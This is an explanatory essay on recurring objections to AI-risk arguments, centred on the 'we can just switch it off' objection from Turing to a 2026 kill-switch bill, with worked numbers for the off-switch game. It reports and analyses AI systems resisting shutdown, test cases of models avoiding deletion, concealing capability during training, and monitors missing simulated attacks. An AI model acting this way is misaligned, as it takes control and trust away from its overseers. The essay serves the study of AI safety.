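# Why objections to AI risk arguments keep returning, and how fields keep track of rebuttals

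## What it means for an objection to be rediscovered

People have argued since the early 1950s about whether intelligent machines could escape human control. Several of the usual reasons for doubting it are almost as old, and so are the published answers to them, yet new writing often repeats one of these reasons without mentioning the earlier exchange. When the physicist Max Tegmark compared the arrival of machines smarter than people to a meteorite heading for Earth, the Internet Governance Project, a group of policy researchers at Georgia Tech, published a reply on its website. The writer argued that AI runs on machines that depend on humans for their operation, and added, "They have an on-off switch." The writer discussed John von Neumann's theory of self-replicating machines and included a footnote on drones in Gaza, but did not mention that people had been discussing the off switch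 for seventy years.

The sentence about the switch could have come from a writer who had never heard of the older discussion, or from one who knew the standard answer and thought it a poor one. Readers who know that discussion will be tempted to assume the writer had never heard of it.

### The argument under attack

The objections at issue all aim at one line of argument, which in its plainest form has four premises:

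1. People may build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems may pursue goals.
3. The goals may differ from ours.
4. Such systems would have reason to resist correction, including attempts to switch them off.

If all four hold, people could lose control of what they have built. It remains open how likely that is and whether the resistance would succeed. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, treats the second question as a separate part of the argument. Grace's outline has three parts: AI systems would be goal-directed, achieving their goals would be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and the systems would be powerful enough to take control of the future from humans. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use five steps, including a rapid cycle of self-improvement that Grace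 treats as only one possible route. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for the tacit assumptions behind claims of this kind, which gives some idea of how much a four-line version leaves out.

The fourth premise sounds the strangest, since a machine has no fear of death. It rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with the final ones. A system that runs a warehouse and a system that proves theorems have different final goals, but neither can do its task while it is off. Each therefore has a reason to stay on, even without a wish to live, if it can reason about its own situation. Each also has a similar reason to resist having its goals rewritten, since a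 warehouse system that somebody turns into a theorem prover will stop running the warehouse.

People dispute how widely this claim applies. Grace accepts that it follows quickly for many agents that always choose whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but they become rivals once energy runs short. By contrast, a machine made of many fixed responses might tidy a house reliably without ever searching for new ways to keep it tidy, and it would then have no reason to stop anyone switching it off. Time horizons matter too. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game should not use up the clock gathering resources to become a better player. So the claim concerns agents that plan some way ahead, and much of the disagreement over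 the fourth premise is about whether future AI systems will be agents of that sort.

"Switch it off" can express two different objections. The Internet Governance Project's writer rejects the second premise, holding that only living things can have purposes. If that is right, nothing in the machine would resist being switched off. Someone else might accept the first three premises but argue that people would notice the trouble and act in time. A rebuttal to this second objection may not answer the first.

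### What counts as rediscovery

An objection is a reason for rejecting a premise or the conclusion of an argument, here usually the argument above. A rebuttal is a published answer to an objection, whether or not it succeeds. An objection is rediscovered when it appears again in a text that mentions neither its earlier statements nor the rebuttals to them. Anyone can check a text for these omissions, but readers usually have to guess what the writer knew.

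Swoboda and colleagues give the standard rebuttal to the objection that people could just switch a dangerous AI off. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human one in nearly every domain, would foresee the attempt and prepare for it. It might copy itself to other machines, or become so embedded in power grids and finance that shutting it down would hurt everyone. These are only examples of the main step in the argument, which is that the system expects people to reach for the switch and has a reason to act before they do.

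### Four causes that look alike

The simplest cause is that the writer does not know the earlier exchange. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist essay by an AI researcher, describes the conditions for this. Before 2012, the researcher had already met the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that colleagues had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, the researcher no longer thought so, and wrote that colleagues were quick to dismiss worried outsiders as ignorant but were often themselves ignorant of the arguments. This is one person's impression, and surveys of what AI researchers have read are a better guide to how common the ignorance is. Grace is a rarer case, a writer who acknowledges the possibility of repetition in advance. In the 2022 post, Grace warns that others may already have filled any gap on its list in the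 "countless writings" that Grace had not read.

Where sceptics publish probably makes this worse. Swoboda and colleagues found sceptics' arguments mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media, and hardly ever in scholarly journals. An opinion piece has no reference list and no referee to ask for one.

In a standing disagreement, the writer knows the rebuttal and finds it unconvincing. The remark about the on-off switch could be an example. Someone who believes that only living things have purposes could read the whole literature on the switch and still make the same remark, because the standard rebuttal starts from the premise that the machine already has a goal. Such a person may see no need to cite a rebuttal whose premise they reject.

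Sometimes an old objection returns in a stronger form that the earlier rebuttal does not answer. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would recognise that it depended on people for energy and chips, and would therefore try to preserve humanity. This argument accepts the main step of the rebuttal, that the system would plan for its own survival, but concludes that this would keep people safe, at least until the whole economy could run without them. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the system could get resources through financial markets, manipulation or hacking. This answer is weaker than their case against the plain switch-off objection, since the system can buy chips only while somebody still makes them. A defender who responds to the stronger objection with the earlier rebuttal is repeating old material without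 answering it.

The remaining cause lies outside the texts. A rebuttal may rest on a fact about the world, and the fact may change.

### "AGI is too far away to worry about"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly whatever people can do. The strength of the objection that AGI is too far away to worry about depends on when someone makes it. The objection combines an estimate of how long AGI will take to arrive with a judgement that preparing for it will take comfortably less time. If preparation takes fifteen years, someone who in 2012 expected AGI in forty years could reasonably have put off the work until 2037.

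For a long time events favoured the objection. *Facing AI extinction* reports that by 2012 several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. The researcher who wrote the essay did not then expect human-level AI within a lifetime. The rebuttal "it is coming soon" was by then out of date, and people had good reason to raise the objection again.

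Deep learning then shifted the evidence the other way, towards an earlier arrival. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI, said it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The institute published the page in December 2024 and revised it in December 2025, so the two years end in either December 2026 or December 2027, depending on whether the revision reaffirmed the forecast. According to Tom Reed's summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If it takes three, the fifteen years of preparation should have begun in 2014.

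People still raise the objection despite all this. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* put a version of it to policymakers in 2025, drawing on a poll by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. In the poll, 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That figure reflects what they think the field should aim for and is not evidence about when AGI will come. The same objection, copied word for word, is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2012, because objectors now have to argue that AGI is far off, which they could once more or less take for granted.

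### Telling the causes apart

A reader can mostly tell whether an objection in a text has been rediscovered by checking three things: whether the text cites a rebuttal, whether it addresses the rebuttal's main step, and whether its wording matches the old version of the objection.

| Cause | Cites a rebuttal? | Meets its main step? | Wording matches the old version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware repetition | No | No | Usually |
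| Standing disagreement | Sometimes | Often, if only by denying it | Often |
| Improved return | Often | Yes, with a new reason | No |
| Change in the facts | Either | The new facts undercut it | Often, but the date differs |

The check on the main step is the most reliable. Writers may cite a paper they haven't read, and a missing citation may only reflect a newspaper's house style. Matching words are weak evidence when the phrase is as obvious as "turn it off", which thousands of people must have thought of on their own. A change from the old wording is better evidence that the writer knows the rebuttal, since few writers reshape an objection to avoid a rebuttal they have never seen. Checking whether a rebuttal is stale requires going back to the rebuttal itself rather than the new text, finding the factual claims it rests on, and seeing whether they still hold.

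Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy who directs the Internet Governance Project, is a good test case for the method. In a January 2026 Georgia Tech news item about Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller says that if a machine is doing something wrong, computer scientists can reprogram it. The item cites no rebuttal, but university news items seldom cite anything. The wording is close to the old objection. The evidence on the main step is mixed. Mueller's remark doesn't consider a system that expects to be reprogrammed and acts to prevent it. But Mueller also holds that an AI would need robots, a power source and infrastructure of its own before it could get beyond human control, which is at least a reason to think resistance would fail.

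*Did AGI write this paper* (2024), the Internet Governance Project's earlier announcement of the work, lists attributing human-like goals and "self-preservation motives" to machines among the fallacies of the risk case. So Mueller knows that self-preservation is part of the argument and rejects it, which makes this look more like standing disagreement than rediscovery. But the disagreement is incomplete. Instrumental convergence derives a machine's reason to stay switched on from its having almost any goal, so a charge of anthropomorphism does not rebut that derivation without also showing that machines will have no goals.

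### Why the cause matters

Better records prevent repetition only when the person raising an objection hasn't seen the rebuttal, and only if somebody has written it down where that person will look. In a standing disagreement, both sides have already read the rebuttal, and progress depends on finding the crux, the claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. For the Internet Governance Project's writer, the crux seems to be whether something that is not alive can have a purpose, which answers about off switches don't address. An objection that returns in an improved form needs a new rebuttal, while a stale one needs somebody to notice the date and revise the entry.

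Records can also preserve mistakes, because a database that marks the switch-off objection as "answered" passes on any flaws in the answer. The standard answer rests on the assumption that the system is better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. It may not hold for a system that programs better than any human but is poor at deceiving people, since such a system might fail to stop them from switching it off.

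People who warn about AI risk also repeat their arguments. In September 2026, a resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a wave of alarm about human extinction. A month later, the science writer Philip Ball pointed out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the claims were "nothing new", that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made them prominent in 2014, and that the press had scarcely examined where they came from. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls an interview in which Ezra Klein asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, about critics who think AI progress is stalling. Yudkowsky joked about telling "Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off the lawn. Newport is one of those critics and hardly neutral, but Yudkowsky's longer time in the debate doesn't rebut them. Their claim is about progress at a particular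 time, so answering it requires looking at what current systems can do.

Grace suspects that one of the risk side's own arguments is out of date. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, so that a machine whose goals left out boredom, say, might fill the future with endless repeats of one perfect moment. Grace replies that people make this sort of mistake when they write down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Systems that learn from examples almost never produce a face without a nose. Grace guesses that people "cached the takeaway" in 2009 and did not revise it when deep learning arrived. Grace also acknowledges that the comparison with faces leaves out a possibility, which is that a system might learn what its trainers value and act accordingly only until it was free to do something else.

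## "We can always switch it off": one objection from 1951 to 2026

The idea of switching off a dangerous machine has a long written record, so a reader can check whether each writer who returns to it mentions the earlier ones. The record begins with *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk by the mathematician Alan Turing (1951), which mostly discussed whether a computer could ever deserve to be called a brain. Near the end, Turing said people dislike the idea of a thinking machine partly because it might outthink its makers. Turing conceded that people might be able to keep such machines in their place, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said the species would still feel "greatly humbled".

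Turing grants that the switch might work and adds that the humiliation would remain, so he is neither raising an objection nor answering one. *Can Digital Computers Think?* discusses Ada Lovelace and the physicist Douglas Hartree on whether machines can originate anything, but names nobody on switching off the power, perhaps because nobody had suggested it. Turing's reference point was the computer at Manchester, a single machine in a single place, and he thought of the danger as something for the next thousand years, so hardly anyone would have asked whether a switch existed.

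### Four claims in one sentence

By 2026 people were asking. That September, Donald Trump said of robots that people would "always have something to stop them". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) set against this the observation that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull". Both could be right, since something that stops a system need not be a single plug. The confusion is common because the sentence "we can always switch it off" packs together four claims:

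1. A switch exists, meaning some way to stop every running copy of the system.
2. People would notice the danger while the switch still worked.
3. The system would not interfere, whether by disabling the switch or by talking people out of using it.
4. Whoever controls the switch would be willing to press it.

The objection depends on all four, so refuting any one of them is enough to answer it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, doubted the second in 1960, when he warned that people may be too slow to intervene.

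It also matters which claim is false. If the third is false, the system resists correction, which is the fourth premise of the risk argument. If only the last is false, people have chosen to keep a dangerous system running, and even someone who thinks machines have no goals can agree that this might happen.

### The chess robot that minds the plug

The best-known rebuttal disputes the third claim. AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented a paper called *The Basic AI Drives* at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008. In the transcript of that presentation, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) starts from a robot that plays chess. He argues that if it behaves badly, "you might think you can just unplug it", but the robot will try to stop you.

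The argument starts by defining an intelligent system, however it was built, as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A powerful enough system can also rewrite its own software, and it has reason to remove any inconsistency that wastes its resources. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel without ending up better off. An agent that removes all such inconsistencies behaves like the rational agent of economics, which scores every outcome with a utility function and picks the action with the highest expected score. If a robot's utility function counts games of chess, being off scores very badly, so the robot has an instrumental reason to stay on. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, later made the same point by saying that a robot can't fetch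 the coffee if it's dead.

Real chess programs play better than any human but don't resist being switched off. They search only through board positions, which don't include the off switch. The argument therefore applies only to a system that can represent its own off switch and act to stop it being used, and whose goal would be hindered by being switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, allows that a system with the goal of turning itself off would be an exception, but calls such goals perverse and irrelevant to most real systems.

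The 2008 talk credits John von Neumann and others for the economics, but it doesn't mention Turing or name anyone who thinks unplugging would be enough. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument on Omohundro's website, roboticists commonly answer "We can always unplug it!" when nervous onlookers ask about safety. Roboticists may well say this, but readers are given no source for the strongest version of the objection. Even early on, the people rebutting the objection weren't citing those who held it.

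Many people heard the rebuttal and rejected it. Omohundro recalled in 2016 that audience members had stood up, red in the face, to shout that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others called the argument anthropomorphic, or said it applied only to evolved systems or only to systems built on logic. These are almost by definition standing disagreements, because the objectors had just sat through the talk. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, is another example. It summarises the 2008 paper, which its writer found through a Vox article, and dismisses it as fantasy.

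### A game with an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley turned the dispute into mathematics. The paper also cites its predecessors better than any earlier work in the dispute. It quotes Turing, credits Omohundro, and builds on a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and others that had posed the problem of designing an agent that lets people switch it off. It also cites sceptics, including a 2015 article about the views of Facebook's AI expert, for the claim that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to.

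The paper uses Turing a little freely. Its quotation skips from the humbled species to the "new danger" that can give us anxiety, omitting a passage where Turing compares the threat to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat. The paper then discusses how hard it would be to implement Turing's idea of turning off the power. Turing had taken the switch for granted, but sixty-five years later the paper treats his remark as a proposal for one.

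The game has two players, a person and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce what it would like to do and wait, leaving the person free to press the switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but doesn't know exactly what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure its incentive to wait as

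Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of waiting and the second is the value of the better alternative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gets 4 more by leaving the switch alone than by acting at once, because the person can tell whether the action is good and the robot can't.

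If the person errs with probability e, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 0.1, waiting is worth 5. At 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above 0.4 the robot does better to bypass the person.

The threshold depends on how sure the robot is. Keeping the stakes at plus or minus 10 and raising its confidence gives these figures:

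| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, the robot defers only while it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. The bottom row shows a machine that is certain of its goal. It gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge and loses by waiting for anyone else, so any doubt about the person's judgment is enough to make it disable the switch, whether or not its certainty is justified. Omohundro's chess robot is such a machine, since it has one fixed goal and no doubts about it.

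Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think deference is always desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also use a more forgiving model of human error than a flat rate e. The person lets an action of value U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable the person is, so mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With β set at 10, the person gets a ±10 decision wrong about 27% of the time and a ±1 decision wrong about 48% of the time. A robot that is 60% confident would therefore defer on the larger decision and act by itself on the smaller one. This is reassuring if people judge better when more is at stake, but they may not when the danger is subtle and technical.

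### What the game assumes

The game partly supports the objection. It shows that the third claim can be true of a capable agent, which Omohundro's argument might lead one to doubt, but only if someone has built the agent in a particular way.

Doubt alone doesn't guarantee deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person send the robot information about their preferences, and finds a similar split. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. The robot in the table's first row has plenty of doubt, yet it bypasses anyone who errs more than 40% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot too unsure of what the person wants will wait, but will be too inefficient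 to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem because more capable systems generally do.

The game also lasts for only one move, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, go and find out, and then decide. Ordinary learning can cause the problem too, because a robot that watches people for long enough grows more confident about what they want, and each gain in confidence moves it down the table.

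The most important assumption is that the robot's objective is the person's good, which the game stipulates. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer points out that developers may have to instil objectives through imperfect training, and that the result may look right during testing but behave differently elsewhere. Conitzer adds that approaches of this family require people to judge well when to shut a system down and then to act on that judgement, and "neither is a given". So even a complete solution to the third claim would leave the second and fourth unaffected.

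Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026 have meanwhile added some evidence to the argument. Some models acted to avoid shutdown, including Anthropic's Claude, as Williams (2025) reported in *If AI attempts to take over world*. Some defied orders to delete another model, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*. People who expected such behaviour take the results as early confirmation, while others reply that testers designed the scenarios to provoke it, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

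### How to be hard to unplug

In 2023, officials at the British foreign ministry asked a visiting AI specialist whether they could just unplug an AI that got too dangerous. The specialist's written answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, sets aside the system's goals and concentrates on the mechanics of stopping it. It describes six properties that make a system hard to stop, which together cover all four claims. Redundancy (the post calls it robustness) and the capacity to spread put the existence of a switch in doubt. Rapid growth and hidden growth mean that nobody notices in time. A system that can defend itself interferes with the shutdown. Once people depend on a system, they would rather not switch it off.

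The post's writer says the post isn't novel and credits the YouTube educator Rob Miles and MIRI with the technical side of the subject, but doesn't mention Turing or Omohundro. These credits are a light form of citation, but they point readers to the earlier discussion. The writer also raises a new question about who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" are and how they would agree to do it, but leaves it mostly open.

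*You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a forum post, answers the first claim with the example of computer viruses. The Morris worm of 1988 and its successors kept multiplying while people pulled plugs, and AI models are also files that anyone can copy. The reply is fair up to a point, but a copied file does nothing until somebody runs it, and the largest models need many expensive chips. Williams goes further and says that AI, with its sprawling data centres, is already past the point where unplugging would work. That doesn't follow for a company that owns the data centres. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that "you literally unplug a cable" to cut off a single site, but he thinks that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

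Distinguishing between shutting down AI at one site and shutting it down worldwide resolves much of the disagreement over the first claim. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot says that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. If the agent has spread a worm, people would have to stop every copy at once, device by device. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a Berkeley centre on AI safety, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could be made to stop working unless it received a message every minute. Authorities could then stop the copies by no longer sending the messages, without having to find them. But no such system covers the world's chips today, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed a related scheme in 2024, thinks countries would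 have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all of the most advanced chips.

Dahlgren's *Just switch it off* starts instead with the second claim. Users must first realise that a model is dangerous, and a model that expects developers to delete it for bad behaviour has reason to look safe during training. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring of a model that newer ones have since overtaken, using 40 simulated attacks with ten trials each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before that break-in. This is encouraging about the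 new system, though the agents got through while an older one was running.

*Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) is the best-referenced reply to the third claim, citing Omohundro, Russell, Soares and Hadfield-Menell. But it opens with a poor example of people who ask "can't we just switch it off?": Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt was warning that AI systems might soon be dangerous enough for people to think seriously about unplugging them, and didn't say that unplugging them would be easy.

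Each of these replies would therefore miss somebody who uses the same words:

| Reply | Claim it answers | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | The system would not interfere | Someone who thinks machines will have no goals |
| *You can't just unplug superintelligence* | A switch exists | Someone talking about a model that only its owner can run |
| Dahlgren | People would notice in time | Someone who would shut systems down on a fixed schedule, without waiting for signs of danger |
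| Hastings-Woodhouse | Mainly that the system would not interfere | Someone who thinks the system would try and fail |

### Who would press it

*Can't we just unplug it?* ends by forecasting that the first real obstacle to a shutdown will be the harm to people who rely on the system, and that emotional attachment may matter as much as money. Several of the experts reporters consulted in September 2026 described much the same difficulty. Papernot told AFP that once companies and public services run on AI, the costs of a shutdown would be enormous because it would also stop everything legitimate. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives work against using it.

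Governments also have to consider their rivals. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. The title refers to the argument that superintelligences from the United States would overrun a country that had switched off its own. If that reasoning is sound, nearly every government would avoid using a kill switch for fear of the others.

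Philosophical work on attachment has begun to appear. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, imagine an AI that mimics human emotion perfectly and begs to go on existing. They ask whether people may unplug it, particularly when limited resources force a choice between the machine and a silent premature infant, and they argue that unplugging it is rational. That they felt a need to argue for this suggests that it won't be obvious to everyone in a position to switch off such a machine.

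In the United States, the objection has turned into a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would make the first claim true by law, at least for systems that stay on their developers' machines. It would also give the power to order a shutdown to a department that doesn't lose revenue from one, but it can't make anyone notice a danger in time. Even on the fourth claim, Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what is shut down and when that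 is justified. In late November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, still wanted it passed before the new Congress sits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Which returns were new

The clearest cases of people raising the objection unaware of its history are questions. In 2023 the British officials asked whether unplugging would work and, by their visitor's account, listened to the answer and filled in parts of it themselves. *If A.I. starts to go off the rails* (Reynolds, 2026) took up the same question in October 2026, prompted by a New Yorker cover on which a man in a lab coat fails to pull out a plug. Reynolds put the question to four chatbots and had one of them merge the replies. According to the merged answer, there is rarely just one plug, the AI might hide what it can do or manipulate the staff, and the biggest barrier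 may be social. Those points cover all four claims without mentioning Turing or Omohundro. By 2026, it seems, anyone who thought to ask could get the rebuttal in seconds, but without learning that it had a history or that anybody had disputed it.

Trump's remark is harder to classify. He used the old wording and didn't mention that a machine might resist, which fits unaware repetition. But AFP reports that he has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, so he had at least heard the argument's conclusion, and we can't infer much about what else a politician knows from a few words at a public appearance. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, is a clearer case of standing disagreement. He told AFP that talk of kill switches encourages the misleading idea that AI might develop a will of its own, when the concrete risk is our growing dependence on it. He thus rejects the worry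 behind the third claim but adds to the worry behind the fourth.

The improved versions of the objection all come from people who accept that an ordinary goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, and who then try to change the goal. *Stopping Superintelligence*, an undated essay that cites Omohundro, argues that careful engineering of the utility function can produce systems that are indifferent to being stopped. If people can stop a system, they can probably reprogram and restart it, which would make its goals adjustable after all. The chess robot example doesn't answer this argument, because the essay already accepts it. The off-switch game is a second improved version, which relies on the machine being uncertain about its goal rather than indifferent to being stopped.

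Conitzer goes furthest and takes up the goal that Omohundro had set aside as perverse. The AI's first goal would be to get itself shut down, and helping people would come second. Conitzer would place it inside two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI capable enough to be dangerous could break out of it, and just outside is a button that switches the AI off. The AI would do its job unless it became capable enough to escape, in which case it would press the button without anyone having to notice the danger or be willing to act. Conitzer acknowledges that this could fail. The AI might choose a destructive way of shutting itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure that it stays off. Its owners, having lost a useful machine, might also strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the AI back on.

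## "It is only a tool with no aims of its own": an objection that came back improved

Conitzer and others who try to give a machine a safer goal accept that it will have one. According to an older objection, a machine is a tool with no aims, so it has no reason to resist anybody. If this objection to the second premise of the risk argument is right, most of the discussion about off switches is unnecessary.

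### Wiener, Samuel and the thermostat

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with this objection. People commonly said that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, a claim Turing had already discussed under Ada Lovelace's name. They inferred that humans would always be able to interfere with a machine. Wiener thought both the premise and the inference were wrong.

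Most of Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines wanting anything. He began with speed, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. He then turned to programs that learn to play checkers. These programs weighed factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. They periodically reviewed past games and changed the weights to favour whatever was associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat its programmer, who had supplied the factors but hadn't chosen the final weights.

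Such a machine pursues whatever measure of success its builders give it. Builders would have to train a machine for nuclear war on war games, since they couldn't use real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that wins the game but destroys the country. Similarly, a bottle factory set to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody buys. Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running should be sure of the purpose they give it.

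He also compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who managed their Roman masters. The comparison does suggest a machine with a will of its own, and his critic could object to that.

The critic was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program. *Science* printed his reply that September, with the word "refutation" in its title. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out that was not put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set. Samuel allowed that programs could rewrite their own rules, and even that machines could design better machines, but only after somebody had told them how. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise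 had to believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel agreed with Wiener that people should put in the purpose they really want, but he thought this was about as easy as setting a thermostat. If you want the house at 70 degrees in the morning, you set the dial to 70, not 32, and you can sleep without worrying that a genie in the furnace will prefer 32.

Their main disagreement is over the thermostat. A single temperature setting captures nearly everything the sleeper wants from the furnace, but an output target leaves out most of what a factory owner wants from a factory. Samuel's reply refutes the idea that the machine is a genie with aims of its own, but the bottle factory went wrong even though its machine had no such aims.

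Samuel also made an exception for neural networks, which people train rather than program step by step, but people who quote him tend to leave it out. He thought these networks might behave unpredictably and therefore dangerously. He saw no threat yet, because the largest ones of the day were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. But he wrote that practical ones would need a much closer look than either he or Wiener had given them. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so Samuel's conclusion is out of date when quoted without the exception.

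Wiener returned to the subject several times. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness" among people bamboozled by the word "machine". In *God and Golem, Inc*, he cited Samuel's account of the checkers program and asked whether a creator can play a real game against its creature if the creature seems to get all its power to act from the creator. The Book of Job raises the same puzzle about God and the Devil. Wiener answered that the game is real if the creator can lose it, and programmers were already losing at checkers. This answers Samuel's slogan rather well, since a person can lose to a program even if, perhaps, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in.

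Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* retells the 1960 exchange, compares Samuel's role to that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun today, and concludes that the debates "remain the same". That fairly describes some later rounds, but the objection changed a good deal in 2012.

### Karnofsky's two kinds of program

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his reasons was that it ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

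His example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. It gains nothing by tricking anybody. Karnofsky described the two kinds of program like this:

- A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
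- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Programmers can build the tool instead of the agent wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this, and that advanced AI probably would too. People at the institute used the term "oracle" for a dangerous agent locked in a box and made to answer questions. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle because the tool isn't trying to get anything and so needs no box.

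Samuel claimed that machines can't have aims of their own. Karnofsky accepted that people could build machines with aims, but proposed that they build machines without them. This turned a claim about what machines are into advice about how to design them. Wiener's examples don't answer that advice, because a tool planning for the bottle factory would display its plan to make far too many bottles, and the owner would reject it.

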